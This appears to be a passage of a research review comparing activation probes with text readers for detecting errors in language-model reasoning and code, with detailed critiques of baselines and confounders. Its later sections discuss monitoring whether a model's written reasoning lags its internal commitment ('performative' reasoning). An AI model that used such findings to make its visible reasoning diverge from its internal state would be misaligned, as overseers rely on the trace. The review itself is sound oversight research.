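In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve problems from three collections: multiple-choice algebra (AQuA), Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12) and competition problems (Olympiad). For each model and collection, they assembled 10,000 training answers and 1,000 test answers. Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The probe was a small neural network that took the last token's hidden state at one layer. The text reader was BERT, which received the prompt and the solution written so far.

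The table shows accuracy in per cent, first before the model wrote anything and then at the end of the solution.

| Model | Problems | BERT, before | Probe, before | BERT, end | Probe, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cn-k12 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 62.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 66.9 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 80.2 |
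| Mistral-7B | Cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 75.9 |

The probe was ahead every time, but with 1,000 test answers a lead of two or three points could be luck. The choice of layer probably also helped the probe. Afzal and colleagues tested a probe at each of Llama's 33 layers and appear to have reported the best test result, whereas they tried BERT only once.

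They also compared BERT and the probe at every tenth of the solution, for 66 comparisons in all. BERT did better in seven, five of them on Mistral's AQuA answers. On those answers, with 60 per cent of the solution written, BERT's accuracy was 67.8 per cent and the probe's was 65.8. The likely reason is that Mistral often wrote that the question was faulty when its result matched none of the options. In one case it calculated 25/189, wrote that option E contained a mistake, and changed E from 20/189 to 25/189. BERT can learn to associate such remarks with wrong answers without processing the algebra. The labels for Mistral are also less reliable, because GPT-4o mini supplied all of them. People marked the Llama test answers, and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91 to 95 per cent of them.

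BERT is a weak text model from 2018, and Afzal and colleagues seem to have fed its vectors into the same kind of small network as the hidden states, without fine-tuning BERT. On Llama's AQuA answers, BERT's accuracy fell slightly as it received more of the solution, so it clearly was not using the mathematical reasoning. The probe did better, which shows that hidden states contain information BERT did not extract, but a stronger text model might have found the same information in the text.

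### A narrower lead on hard maths

Subhnil and colleagues made a much larger comparison, in which Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote 144,000 reasoning traces on 35,854 hard maths problems. The probe was a small transformer that read hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at each step of the trace. The text reader was a gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up many small decision trees. It used eleven features of the trace, including the frequency of sentences with verification, derivation or backtracking (identified by lists of cue words), the position of the final answer, and the number of sentences.

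The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, against 0.78 for the text reader on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The 95 per cent interval for this lead runs from about 0.03 to 0.04 for both models, so the lead is real. But Subhnil and colleagues had decided before evaluating any probe that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states, and this lead was smaller.

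A better text reader might narrow the gap further. For the 8B model, logistic regression on the same eleven features reached an AUROC of only 0.738. The gradient-boosted classifier scored 0.035 higher, and the probe beat that classifier by about the same amount. None of the features involves checking the mathematics, which a language model could at least attempt. But an extraction error put the probe at a disadvantage. In about half the traces, the hidden state that should have represented the final step came from an earlier step, and Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the test with corrected positions.

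### Which wrong answers the probe misses

AUROC treats all wrong answers alike. Subhnil and colleagues also sorted them by whether the model could still have recovered. To estimate the chance of success from a given point in a trace, they cut the trace there, let the model continue 8 or 16 times, and calculated the share of these rollouts that ended in a correct answer.

The best reachable value at a point is the highest success rate there or at any later point in the trace. Once this value drops to 0.1 or lower, the trace counts as unrecoverable. The threshold is slightly above 1/16, so a single lucky success in 16 rollouts does not make a trace recoverable.

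Suppose the success rates at five successive points are 0.75, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0. The best reachable value at each point is the highest rate from that point onward, which gives 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The trace is still recoverable at the second point, because the rate later returns to 0.5, but it becomes unrecoverable at the fourth. This method gives three failure types. In the table, a wrong answer counts as missed if the probe gave it a score of at least 0.5.

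| Failure type | Best reachable value | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0.1 or lower from the start | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined by a single step | Above 0.1 at first, then 0.1 or lower | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | Above 0.1 throughout | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are compatible with good calibration. Only about 17 per cent of the 8B model's traces were wrong, so a calibrated score rarely falls below 0.5. A higher cut-off would catch more wrong answers but also flag more correct ones.

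The probe was best at flagging near misses, the rarest type, and it missed most of the traces that a single step had ruined. Trace length, the position of the answer, difficulty and the best reachable value at the start explain part of this difference between types. When Subhnil and colleagues controlled for them, it shrank from 35 to 12 percentage points for the 8B model and from 22 to 4 for the 4B model. They did not measure how often the text reader missed each type, so it may have the same weakness.

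A second probe on the same hidden states reversed the order. For wrong traces, it was trained to predict the rollout success rates instead of the final label. The original probe scored a random ruined trace from the 8B model above a random near miss 76 per cent of the time, while the second probe did so 40 per cent of the time. The probes differ in several other design choices, but the targets probably explain much of the reversal, because a near miss by definition still has a success rate above 0.1 at the end of the trace and a ruined trace does not. The second probe was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, by about 0.025 in AUROC.

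Hidden states were no better than trace length for finding the step that ruined a trace. Such steps usually come late, so a simple rule can pick the step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. For example, a fraction of 0.75 gives step 15 in a trace numbered from 0 to 20. On the 4B model, this rule came within two steps of the right one in 47 per cent of traces. A probe trained on hidden states did so in 46 per cent, and did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two ways of weighting the training loss. On the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 43 per cent, against 50 for the rule. The labels are noisy because they come from few rollouts, which limits how well any method can score.

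How well a classifier told capability gaps from traces ruined by a single step depended on the form of the activations it used. On the 8B model, a classifier on ordinary hidden states had an AUROC of 0.65, below the best baseline's 0.67. The baselines could use the question, its difficulty, the trace and the token probabilities, but not the activations. The same classifier reached 0.72 with features from transcoders, which approximate part of each layer's computation using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

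### Judging code

Running tests gives a clear label for whether a program is correct. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) compares several readouts on programs from six code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Its probe, AutoProbe, learns how much weight to give hidden states from several layers at the first and last tokens of the whole output and of the code within it. An earlier probe, OpenIA, uses only the last token at the last layer.

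On the text side, one classifier used vectors from CodeT5+, a pretrained model for code. The model that had written the program and o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, were also prompted to judge its correctness. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six code models. Repository code belongs to an existing project and depends on its other files.

| Task | AutoProbe | OpenIA | CodeT5+ | Same model as judge | o4-mini as judge |
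|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone code passes its tests | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Standalone code compiles | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Repository code passes its tests | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Repository code compiles | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Code passes security checks | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

o4-mini predicted whether standalone code passes its tests far better than any probe did. It can work out what a short program does, and it was much more capable than the models it judged. It may also have seen solutions in training, since the tasks come from two public benchmarks from 2021. The trained classifiers, including the probes, had the added disadvantage of learning on one benchmark and predicting on the other.

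The probe's lead on repository code is less impressive than it looks, because most of these programs fail their tests. Calling every program incorrect would give an accuracy of about 0.82 on the full dataset, the same as AutoProbe. Weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect programs in proportion to their numbers, gives less credit to that strategy. On this measure, the constant answer would get about 0.73, while o4-mini got 0.77 and AutoProbe 0.78. The judge also lacked the project's other files, which may explain why it did so much worse here than on standalone code.

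AutoProbe's clearest win was on security. The security label depends on Bandit and CodeQL, two programs that search code for known risky patterns. A trained classifier can learn what these tools flag. The judge, o4-mini, received no examples and could be marked wrong for spotting a real weakness that neither tool covers. This would explain why CodeT5+ also did much better than o4-mini. CodeT5+ was the best text reader on this task, ranking below AutoProbe but slightly above the other probe, OpenIA. When the code models judged their own programs, most of their security scores were what they would have got by calling every program secure.

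Token probabilities can also match a probe on code. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over repeated passes, and measured AUROC by comparing answers to the same question. For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe scored 0.842 and the entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the log probability of the program did better than the probe, at 0.703 against 0.677.

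The DiffuCoder test had only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the probe's layer by its score on those same attempts, so a lead of 0.004 is too small to be meaningful. The probe does respond to more than style, however. When Miglani and colleagues made small edits to programs, such as changing < to <=, it still separated passing from failing versions with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69.

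### How much depends on the text reader

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports one of the largest leads for a probe. After the first reasoning step on maths problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that counted words. The paper calls the difference a "concealment gap" and treats it as evidence that the model hides what it knows about its errors. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because a classifier that counts words could easily miss a wrong equation that a person would see at once.

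In the same study, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.953 on full traces from 200 problems, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five sampled answers, 0.721 for the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, and 0.674 for its stated confidence. The comparison did not include a separate reader of the full trace. In a second analysis of the same model, with 89 traces, the full-trace probe reached only 0.800, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

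*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* offers a better test, because several text readers received the same text. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. It had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The readouts covered the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test excluded traces that had already stated an answer by then, which left 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong.

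| Readout | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities (mean and minimum) | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
| Word counts | 0.641 |
| Probe | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.770 |

DeBERTa, an improved successor to BERT, did slightly better than the probe, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The probe clearly beat the other two text readers. The Qwen model did worse than word counts, so a larger reader was not automatically better.

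The tie with DeBERTa did not hold under different labels. Ouro often kept writing after it had answered, and the original labels used its last answer. When the study used the first answer instead, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. The text readers did well again on a second set of harder puzzles, whose labels also used the first answer. In a within-question comparison of 73 pairs, the probe ranked the correct answer higher 74 per cent of the time, DeBERTa 72 per cent and word counts 75 per cent.

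The choice of text reader can therefore matter more than the choice between text and activations. On the first set of puzzles, with the original labels, AUROC differed by 0.218 between the worst and best text readers and by 0.012 between the best text reader and the probe. On standalone code, replacing the model's own judgement with that of o4-mini raised accuracy from 0.43 to 0.94 and moved the text readout from well below the probe to well above it.

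## What do activations add once the text is known?

A probe can do well on its own and still add nothing to a good text reader. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, and the text reader flags 60 of them while the probe flags 50. If those 50 are all among the 60, the probe adds nothing. If only 10 are, the probe catches all 40 errors that the text reader missed. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so they cannot show how much the probe adds.

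### Measuring added value

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a way to measure it. They wanted to know what hidden states encode about grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The usual method was to train one probe on the hidden states and another on a baseline, such as the word by itself, and subtract one score from the other. But hidden states that encoded only the ambiguous cases would score below the baseline, because most words are not ambiguous, even though they would supply exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the hidden states together. Applied to error detection, this gives:

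added value = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

The baseline can contain anything available without activations, including the text, the token probabilities and facts about the question.

Strictly speaking, hidden states hold no information that the text lacks, because the model computes them from the prompt and the tokens written so far, and anyone with that text and a copy of the model could recompute them. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains the same information as the original but is useless to a reader without the key. The added value of hidden states is therefore a measure of usable information, or how much more a particular kind of classifier can extract when it receives them along with the text. This value can look large when the text-only baseline is weak, and it can shrink when someone builds a better one.

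### A baseline with five parts

Li and colleagues measured how much activations add to a baseline for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. The first is open recall, the catalogue-number task, where only a nonexistent number counts as an error. The second is multiple choice, where the model picks one of four options. The baseline combines five blocks of information.

| Block | Open recall | Multiple choice |
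|---|---|---|
| Answer | The catalogue numbers in the response | The chosen letter |
| Form | Length, format, count and position of the numbers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | The full response | The text of the chosen option |
| Generation | Token probabilities, agreement across samples, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement across samples |
| Prompt | The prompt | The question and all four options |

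They combined the blocks by two-level stacking. At the first level, a separate logistic regression turned each of the five blocks into one score. At the second, another logistic regression combined the five scores into a prediction. To measure what the activations added, they gave the second level a sixth score, from a probe on a layer about 70 per cent of the way through the model, and changed nothing else. Because the probe contributed a single number, its thousands of inputs could not outweigh the other blocks.

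| Model | Task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Added value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama | Open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen | Multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama | Multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

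All four gains are positive, but the probes that did best alone added least. On open recall, Qwen's probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 alone but added less than 0.002 to the full baseline. The catalogue numbers alone already gave 0.9826, and even a perfect readout could have added only 0.011 to the full baseline.

A better probe added only slightly more to what the text already provides. For each catalogue number, Li and colleagues wrote a short statement that it exists, and they trained a probe on the hidden states for those statements. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its added value over the text rose only to 0.0043.

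The baseline for open recall may be strong largely because it memorises numbers. The same invented number can appear in answers to different prompts, so a classifier can learn from the training data that this number is fake. Li and colleagues tried to keep any number from appearing in both the training and test data, but 99 per cent of the records were linked through shared prompts or numbers. In another test, they divided the numbers into five groups and tested on one group at a time. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809, and the probe's added value rose to 0.029. They also had to redefine the labels for this test, so the two results are not directly comparable, but we would expect this change if memorised numbers had left the probe little to add.

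The multiple-choice gains depend on what the baseline contains. The original text block contained only the chosen option, which left out the explanation Llama usually gave in its responses (median length 886 characters). When Li and colleagues added the full response, Llama's baseline rose to 0.7689 and the gain from activations fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen's results barely changed, as it usually answered with just the letter.

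Removing the generation block had the opposite effect. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the value added by the probe rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The combined prediction fell from 0.849 to 0.825, so the roughly ninefold increase in added value does not mean the probe became nine times as useful.

Stacking also lowered the baseline's score. Qwen's generation block alone scored 0.8256, slightly more than all five blocks together, so the probe's gain was 0.023 over the best single block, compared with 0.029 over the stack. Li and colleagues had set a limit of 0.02 for losses from stacking, and only Llama's multiple-choice gain was clearly larger than that.

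None of these comparisons includes a strong text reader. The text baseline uses word and character counts and doesn't try to answer the question independently. A model that knew more about cybersecurity than Qwen or Llama might recognise many of the wrong choices, which would leave the probe less to add. The same caution applies to the maths traces of Subhnil and colleagues, where adding a probe's score to eleven text features raised AUROC.

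### The first 48 tokens of a logic answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a preprint by Jan Kirin now in its fourth version, shows that a large gain can shrink quickly. The study applied a probe and several text readers to the first 48 tokens of the looped model Ouro-RLTT's reasoning on logic puzzles.

Kirin reports a gain of 0.243 (interval 0.129 to 0.365) on the first set of questions, where the probe scored 0.758 and token probabilities scored 0.515. But the combined classifier gave the token probabilities almost no weight, so the gain is effectively the difference between the two separate scores. The baseline also omitted difficulty, although prompt length and the number of proof steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. With these two measures in the baseline and the combined classifier repaired, the gain fell to 0.073, and its interval included zero.

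Kirin had seen the first result before making that check, so he repeated the test on 1,164 new questions with a plan fixed in advance. The new baseline used the token probabilities and six facts about each question, including its length, the depth of the proof and the correct option.

| Readout, second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 |
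| Probe | 0.683 |
| All of them | 0.734 |

The gain is now 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, and Kirin calls it unresolved. The software breaks ties arbitrarily when it splits the questions into training and testing groups, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 ways of breaking them. Kirin included the correct option in the baseline because a probe could read it from the hidden states. This may make the baseline stronger than one an overseer could have, because nobody knows the correct option for a new question.

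Difficulty cannot explain the whole signal, because the probe ranked 74 per cent of the pairs correctly in the within-question comparison, against 52 per cent for the difficulty baseline. But DeBERTa and the TF-IDF reader did about as well as the probe. Across questions, adding the hidden states to a TF-IDF reader that already had difficulty information improved its score by only 0.014, with an interval that included zero.

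The probe seems to pick up something related to how soon the model will commit to an answer. In 78 per cent of the 237 such pairs in the whole second set, the wrong answer came earlier in its trace than the right answer did in its own. The probe ranked 76 per cent of those pairs correctly, but only 52 per cent of the rest. Nearly all the answers came after the 48 tokens the probe read, so it was not reading them directly. Kirin suggests that the model may be moving quickly towards a wrong answer, and that the early tokens already show signs of this. He checked the timing only after seeing the results, so this explanation needs a new test.

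The within-question result has not carried over to other settings so far. The probe correctly ranked 53 per cent of 253 pairs on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and 57 per cent of 102 pairs on a second version of Ouro. Both intervals include chance, but neither rules out a modest effect. The preprint has a single author, Kirin, and its positive results come from one looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, whose weights are not public, on one kind of logic puzzle. The study is still useful because it holds difficulty fixed and Kirin discloses which tests came after the results.

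### Other explanations for a gain

Question difficulty is probably the most common confounder. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three forms of it. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so a probe can do well by recognising the subject. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones. And some questions have faulty answer keys. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error, and a probe can learn that answers to questions of this type are usually marked wrong.

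Seo and colleagues estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone and subtract that from its full score. The difference roughly measures what comes from the model's own state. But some information may be available from both sources, since a question on an obscure subject is also one the model is unsure about, and the subtraction attributes all of this overlap to the question. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question avoids the problem, but this only works for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

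Length is another confounder. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple statistics of answer length often matched or beat semantic entropy at detecting errors in short factual answers. The labels can make this worse, because many studies mark an answer wrong if it shares too few words with the reference answer, as measured by ROUGE, which is sensitive to length. One readout based on how many directions the hidden states span had an AUROC of 0.925 for Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches. When a language model marked the answers by meaning instead, the AUROC fell to 0.678. A length baseline would help expose such results, but the labels also need to be correct.

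A probe can also score well because the answer is already in the text it reads. In an earlier test, Kirin cut each logic answer just before its "final answer" line and described the probe as reading the text before the answer. An audit then found that the correct conclusion appeared before the cut in 56 per cent of the answers. The probe could have been checking a stated answer rather than predicting a future one. Both are useful, but a text reader can also check a stated answer.

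*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of the six datasets it examined put the answers into the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, simply comparing the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. On the two datasets where the model wrote its own answers, HaluBench and RAGTruth, this comparison was at chance. Probes trained on labelled hidden states reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, but all 22 methods tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

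The HaluBench result shows that the probes detected more than differences in wording between two given answers, but not that activations add anything to the text. The text baseline was not trained on the labels, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test a classifier trained on the text of the question and response. Such a classifier, using DeBERTa or even word counts, might have done as well as the probes.

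When a token limit cuts answers off, a method meant to predict correctness can end up predicting length instead. This may have happened with David's 512-token limit. When Kirin stopped Ouro after 224 new tokens on GSM8K, 60.6 per cent of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2 per cent of the answers he could extract were correct. A fair test needs a limit high enough for nearly all answers to finish, with unfinished answers reported separately.

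Leakage between training and test data is the easiest of these problems to prevent, at least in principle. In an earlier paper, Kirin made several training examples from each item and split them at random, so versions of the same item landed on both sides. Splitting by question prevents this, but it would not prevent the leakage in the study by Li and colleagues, where different prompts repeat the same catalogue numbers, which can be memorised. Examples that share anything that could give the label away, such as a fact, a source document or a template, have to be kept on the same side of the split.

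### Making the baseline a fair opponent

Probes usually have a large advantage over competing methods because they learn from labelled answers. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show how much this matters in *Confidence Without Cause*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B groups of four physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. A probe had to predict whether this detail would noticeably lower the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This differs from predicting whether an answer is correct, but comparing the probe with other methods raises the same issues.

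Mishra and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.760. A simple classifier they trained on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, using the same labels, reached 0.727, which was too close to the probe's score to establish a difference. The probe's lead was much larger over an untrained language model acting as judge, which scored 0.480. Training on labels did not bring every baseline close to the probe, since a classifier trained on the reasoning text reached only 0.599.

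The text reader also needs enough ability to understand the mistakes. A fair comparison would include a reader fine-tuned on the same answers as the probe, to test whether the labels alone explain the probe's lead. It would also include a strong language model that can attempt the question, to test whether the error is visible to someone who knows the subject. Researchers should also choose the probe's layer without looking at the test data, or give the text readers as many attempts as the number of layers tried.

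The baseline alone and the baseline with the probe then have to score the same answers. Li et al. and Mishra et al. repeatedly resample whole groups of related answers and compute the difference in AUROC each time. This gives an interval for the difference itself, which separate intervals for the two AUROCs do not. The baseline's AUROC should appear next to the gain, because the same probe on the same questions can add 0.03 to a baseline of 0.82 or 0.26 to a baseline of 0.57.

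### Could a small gain still matter?

Someone who favours probes could accept all of this and still argue that average gain is the wrong measure. Most errors may be obvious from the text, and an overseer will catch those without activations. If activations help with the few that remain, they could be valuable even if they barely raise AUROC.

A small gain in AUROC can come from a large improvement on a few errors. AUROC is the average, over all wrong answers, of the share of correct answers that score higher. Suppose the text gives no sign of 5 per cent of the errors, so the baseline ranks them at chance, 0.5. If a probe raises that to 0.9 and leaves the other errors unchanged, total AUROC rises by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Qwen's gain of 0.0016 on open recall could come from about 3 of its 693 wrong answers improving this much, or equally from a negligible improvement spread over all of them.

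Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, selected wrong answers whose meaning stayed the same when they asked the model the same question 15 more times. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions. The selection almost guarantees such low scores, since semantic entropy measures disagreement and these answers have none. Probes still reached 0.69 to 0.86, which shows that activations can help where repeated sampling fails.

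As an alternative to repeated sampling, Tan and colleagues gave the question and answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. This counts as a text readout because it needs only text from the model under assessment. The table shows the results for repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states scored 0.8250 on the same task.

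| Second model | Second model alone | Combined with Qwen2.5-7B's own probe | Added by Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8129 | 0.8357 | 0.0228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.8125 | 0.8453 | 0.0328 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8689 | 0.8689 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8740 | 0.8794 | 0.0054 |

The original model's hidden states add two or three points when the second model is small, but almost nothing when it is large. This is probably because a larger model can answer more of the questions correctly, so Llama-3.1-70B can detect an error even when Qwen2.5-7B repeats it every time. These are single estimates without intervals, and they cover only short factual answers. They suggest that activations help most when there is no model available that can answer more of the questions, as when someone is overseeing the most capable model.

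Kirin ran the closest test on reasoning traces, using logic answers that agreed with every other usable sample for the same question. The early probe still separated right from wrong answers in this group, with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of the 1,855 answers were wrong, and adding the probe to a baseline with agreement, length, token probabilities and question facts did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept. With so few errors, even a better readout that caught half of them and flagged a tenth of the correct answers would produce 18 correct warnings and about 182 false ones.

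Li and colleagues planned to measure how much activations add separately for answers with high and low token probabilities, which would have addressed the reply directly. They dropped the analysis because a numerical fault had corrupted the probabilities.

A convincing test would start with a strong text reader and a new set of questions. The researchers would keep only the answers that the reader rates as very likely to be correct, then test whether a probe on the hidden states can identify the wrong ones. They would probably need several hundred such errors to get a narrow confidence interval, and would report how many the probe catches at a false-alarm rate an overseer could tolerate. They should also put as much effort into a second text reader as into the probe. If the probe finds errors that both readers miss, and the baseline already accounts for question difficulty, a small gain in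 AUROC would be worth having.

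## When during reasoning do the text and the activations part ways?

A model's answer can be settled well before it appears in the reasoning trace. For example, a model given a history question with four options may write several paragraphs comparing them, even though it would have picked the same option before writing any of those paragraphs. During those paragraphs, a probe on the hidden states may be able to predict the answer when someone reading the text cannot.

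*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines answer onset as the first token at which the text reveals the answer. It defines commitment time as the first earlier point at which the model prefers its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and doesn't change afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens between the two. If a model prefers option B from token 40 onward and writes it at token 600, the lead is 560 tokens. Commitment time can only be identified in hindsight, because no one can tell at token 40 whether the preference will last.

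Most studies of how early the activations reveal an answer predict which answer the model will give, not whether it is correct. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked small models whether sentences contained anachronisms. A probe applied to Qwen2.5-1.5B before any reasoning predicted the model's eventual yes or no with an AUROC of 0.988, but only 67 per cent of the model's answers were correct.

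### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues looked for early answers in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and from the much harder GPQA-Diamond. They cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice from the part before the cut, using three methods:

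- An attention probe pooled the hidden states of all the tokens so far. Boppana and colleagues trained it on MMLU-Redux traces cut at random points and applied it unchanged to GPQA.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning at the cut and compared the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D.
- A text reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the partial trace and named the option the model was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no indication.

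On MMLU, the probe and forced answering did well from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader caught up later. Averaged over all positions in R1's traces, the best probe predicted the final choice 88 per cent of the time. On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer is predictable. Goodfire stresses in its summary of *Reasoning Theater* that the word does not imply deception.

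To measure this, they fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and compared the slopes. If the text reader's accuracy rises by 60 percentage points from start to finish and the probe's rises by 15, the slopes differ by about 0.45.

| Model | Questions | Probe and text reader | Forced answering and text reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
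| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A difference in slopes ignores any constant lead. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the text reader throughout would score zero. R1's 0.012 on GPQA therefore means the probe and the text reader improved at almost the same pace, though the probe was still somewhat ahead. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, where the difference in slopes on GPQA is about half that on MMLU.

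Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at this task. The best one predicted R1's choice on MMLU 32 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for an attention probe trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues infer that not every token's hidden state contains the model's answer, so a probe has to look across many tokens. That is plausible, but they trained the linear probe with settings tuned for the attention probe, whose own accuracy fell from 88 to 25 per cent when the learning rate was 100 times lower. Cox and colleagues got very good results on some tasks with linear probes on single tokens, but they trained and tested each probe at one fixed position. The near-chance result may apply only to a single linear probe that has to work anywhere in a long trace.

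### The text reader's instructions

The prompt told Gemini not to solve the question, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. The probe had no such restrictions. It was trained to predict the final choice and could use anything in the hidden states, including any sign of which option was correct. Gemini's "N/A" replies presumably also counted as misses, whereas a probe guessing at random would be right about a quarter of the time.

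A text reader that was free to solve the questions would probably have done far better on MMLU, because R1 answers most of them correctly and another capable model could often predict its choice from the question alone. The gap therefore measures how long R1's text takes to indicate a choice. It doesn't show that the hidden states contain information that a text reader could not work out.

But the instructions can't explain the difference between MMLU and GPQA. Forced answering doesn't use the text reader, and it predicted R1's final choice much better at the start of MMLU traces than at the start of GPQA traces. So R1 does seem to settle earlier on easier questions. It may also settle some GPQA answers early. At the start of the reasoning, at least one of the two methods, the probe or forced answering, picked R1's final choice on about 60 per cent of GPQA questions. At least one of two random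 guesses would match it on 44 per cent.

Forced answering also doesn't require access to hidden states. Anyone who can cut a trace short and make the same model answer at that point can get much of the early information the probe provides, although each cut takes extra computation.

### Backtracking and stopping early

If a model has already settled on an answer, a "wait" or "let me reconsider" in its trace might not reflect any real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90 per cent or more and never fell below that. These traces had 20 marked steps per 1,000, compared with 45 per 1,000 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS the rates were 53 and 96.

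*Reasoning Theater* says in its abstract that steps such as backtracking occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. That wording is too strong for a twofold difference. Question difficulty could also produce the difference, because a hard question is likely to lower the probe's confidence and give the model more reason to backtrack.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether reconsiderations follow shifts in the probe's confidence. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a 20-point shift as in stretches without a shift. The pattern did not hold on GPQA, the results for GPT-OSS were mixed, and the results varied considerably with the window and threshold used. So although frequent backtracking is a sign of uncertainty in the trace as a whole, a single "wait" is poor evidence that the model's preferred answer has just changed.

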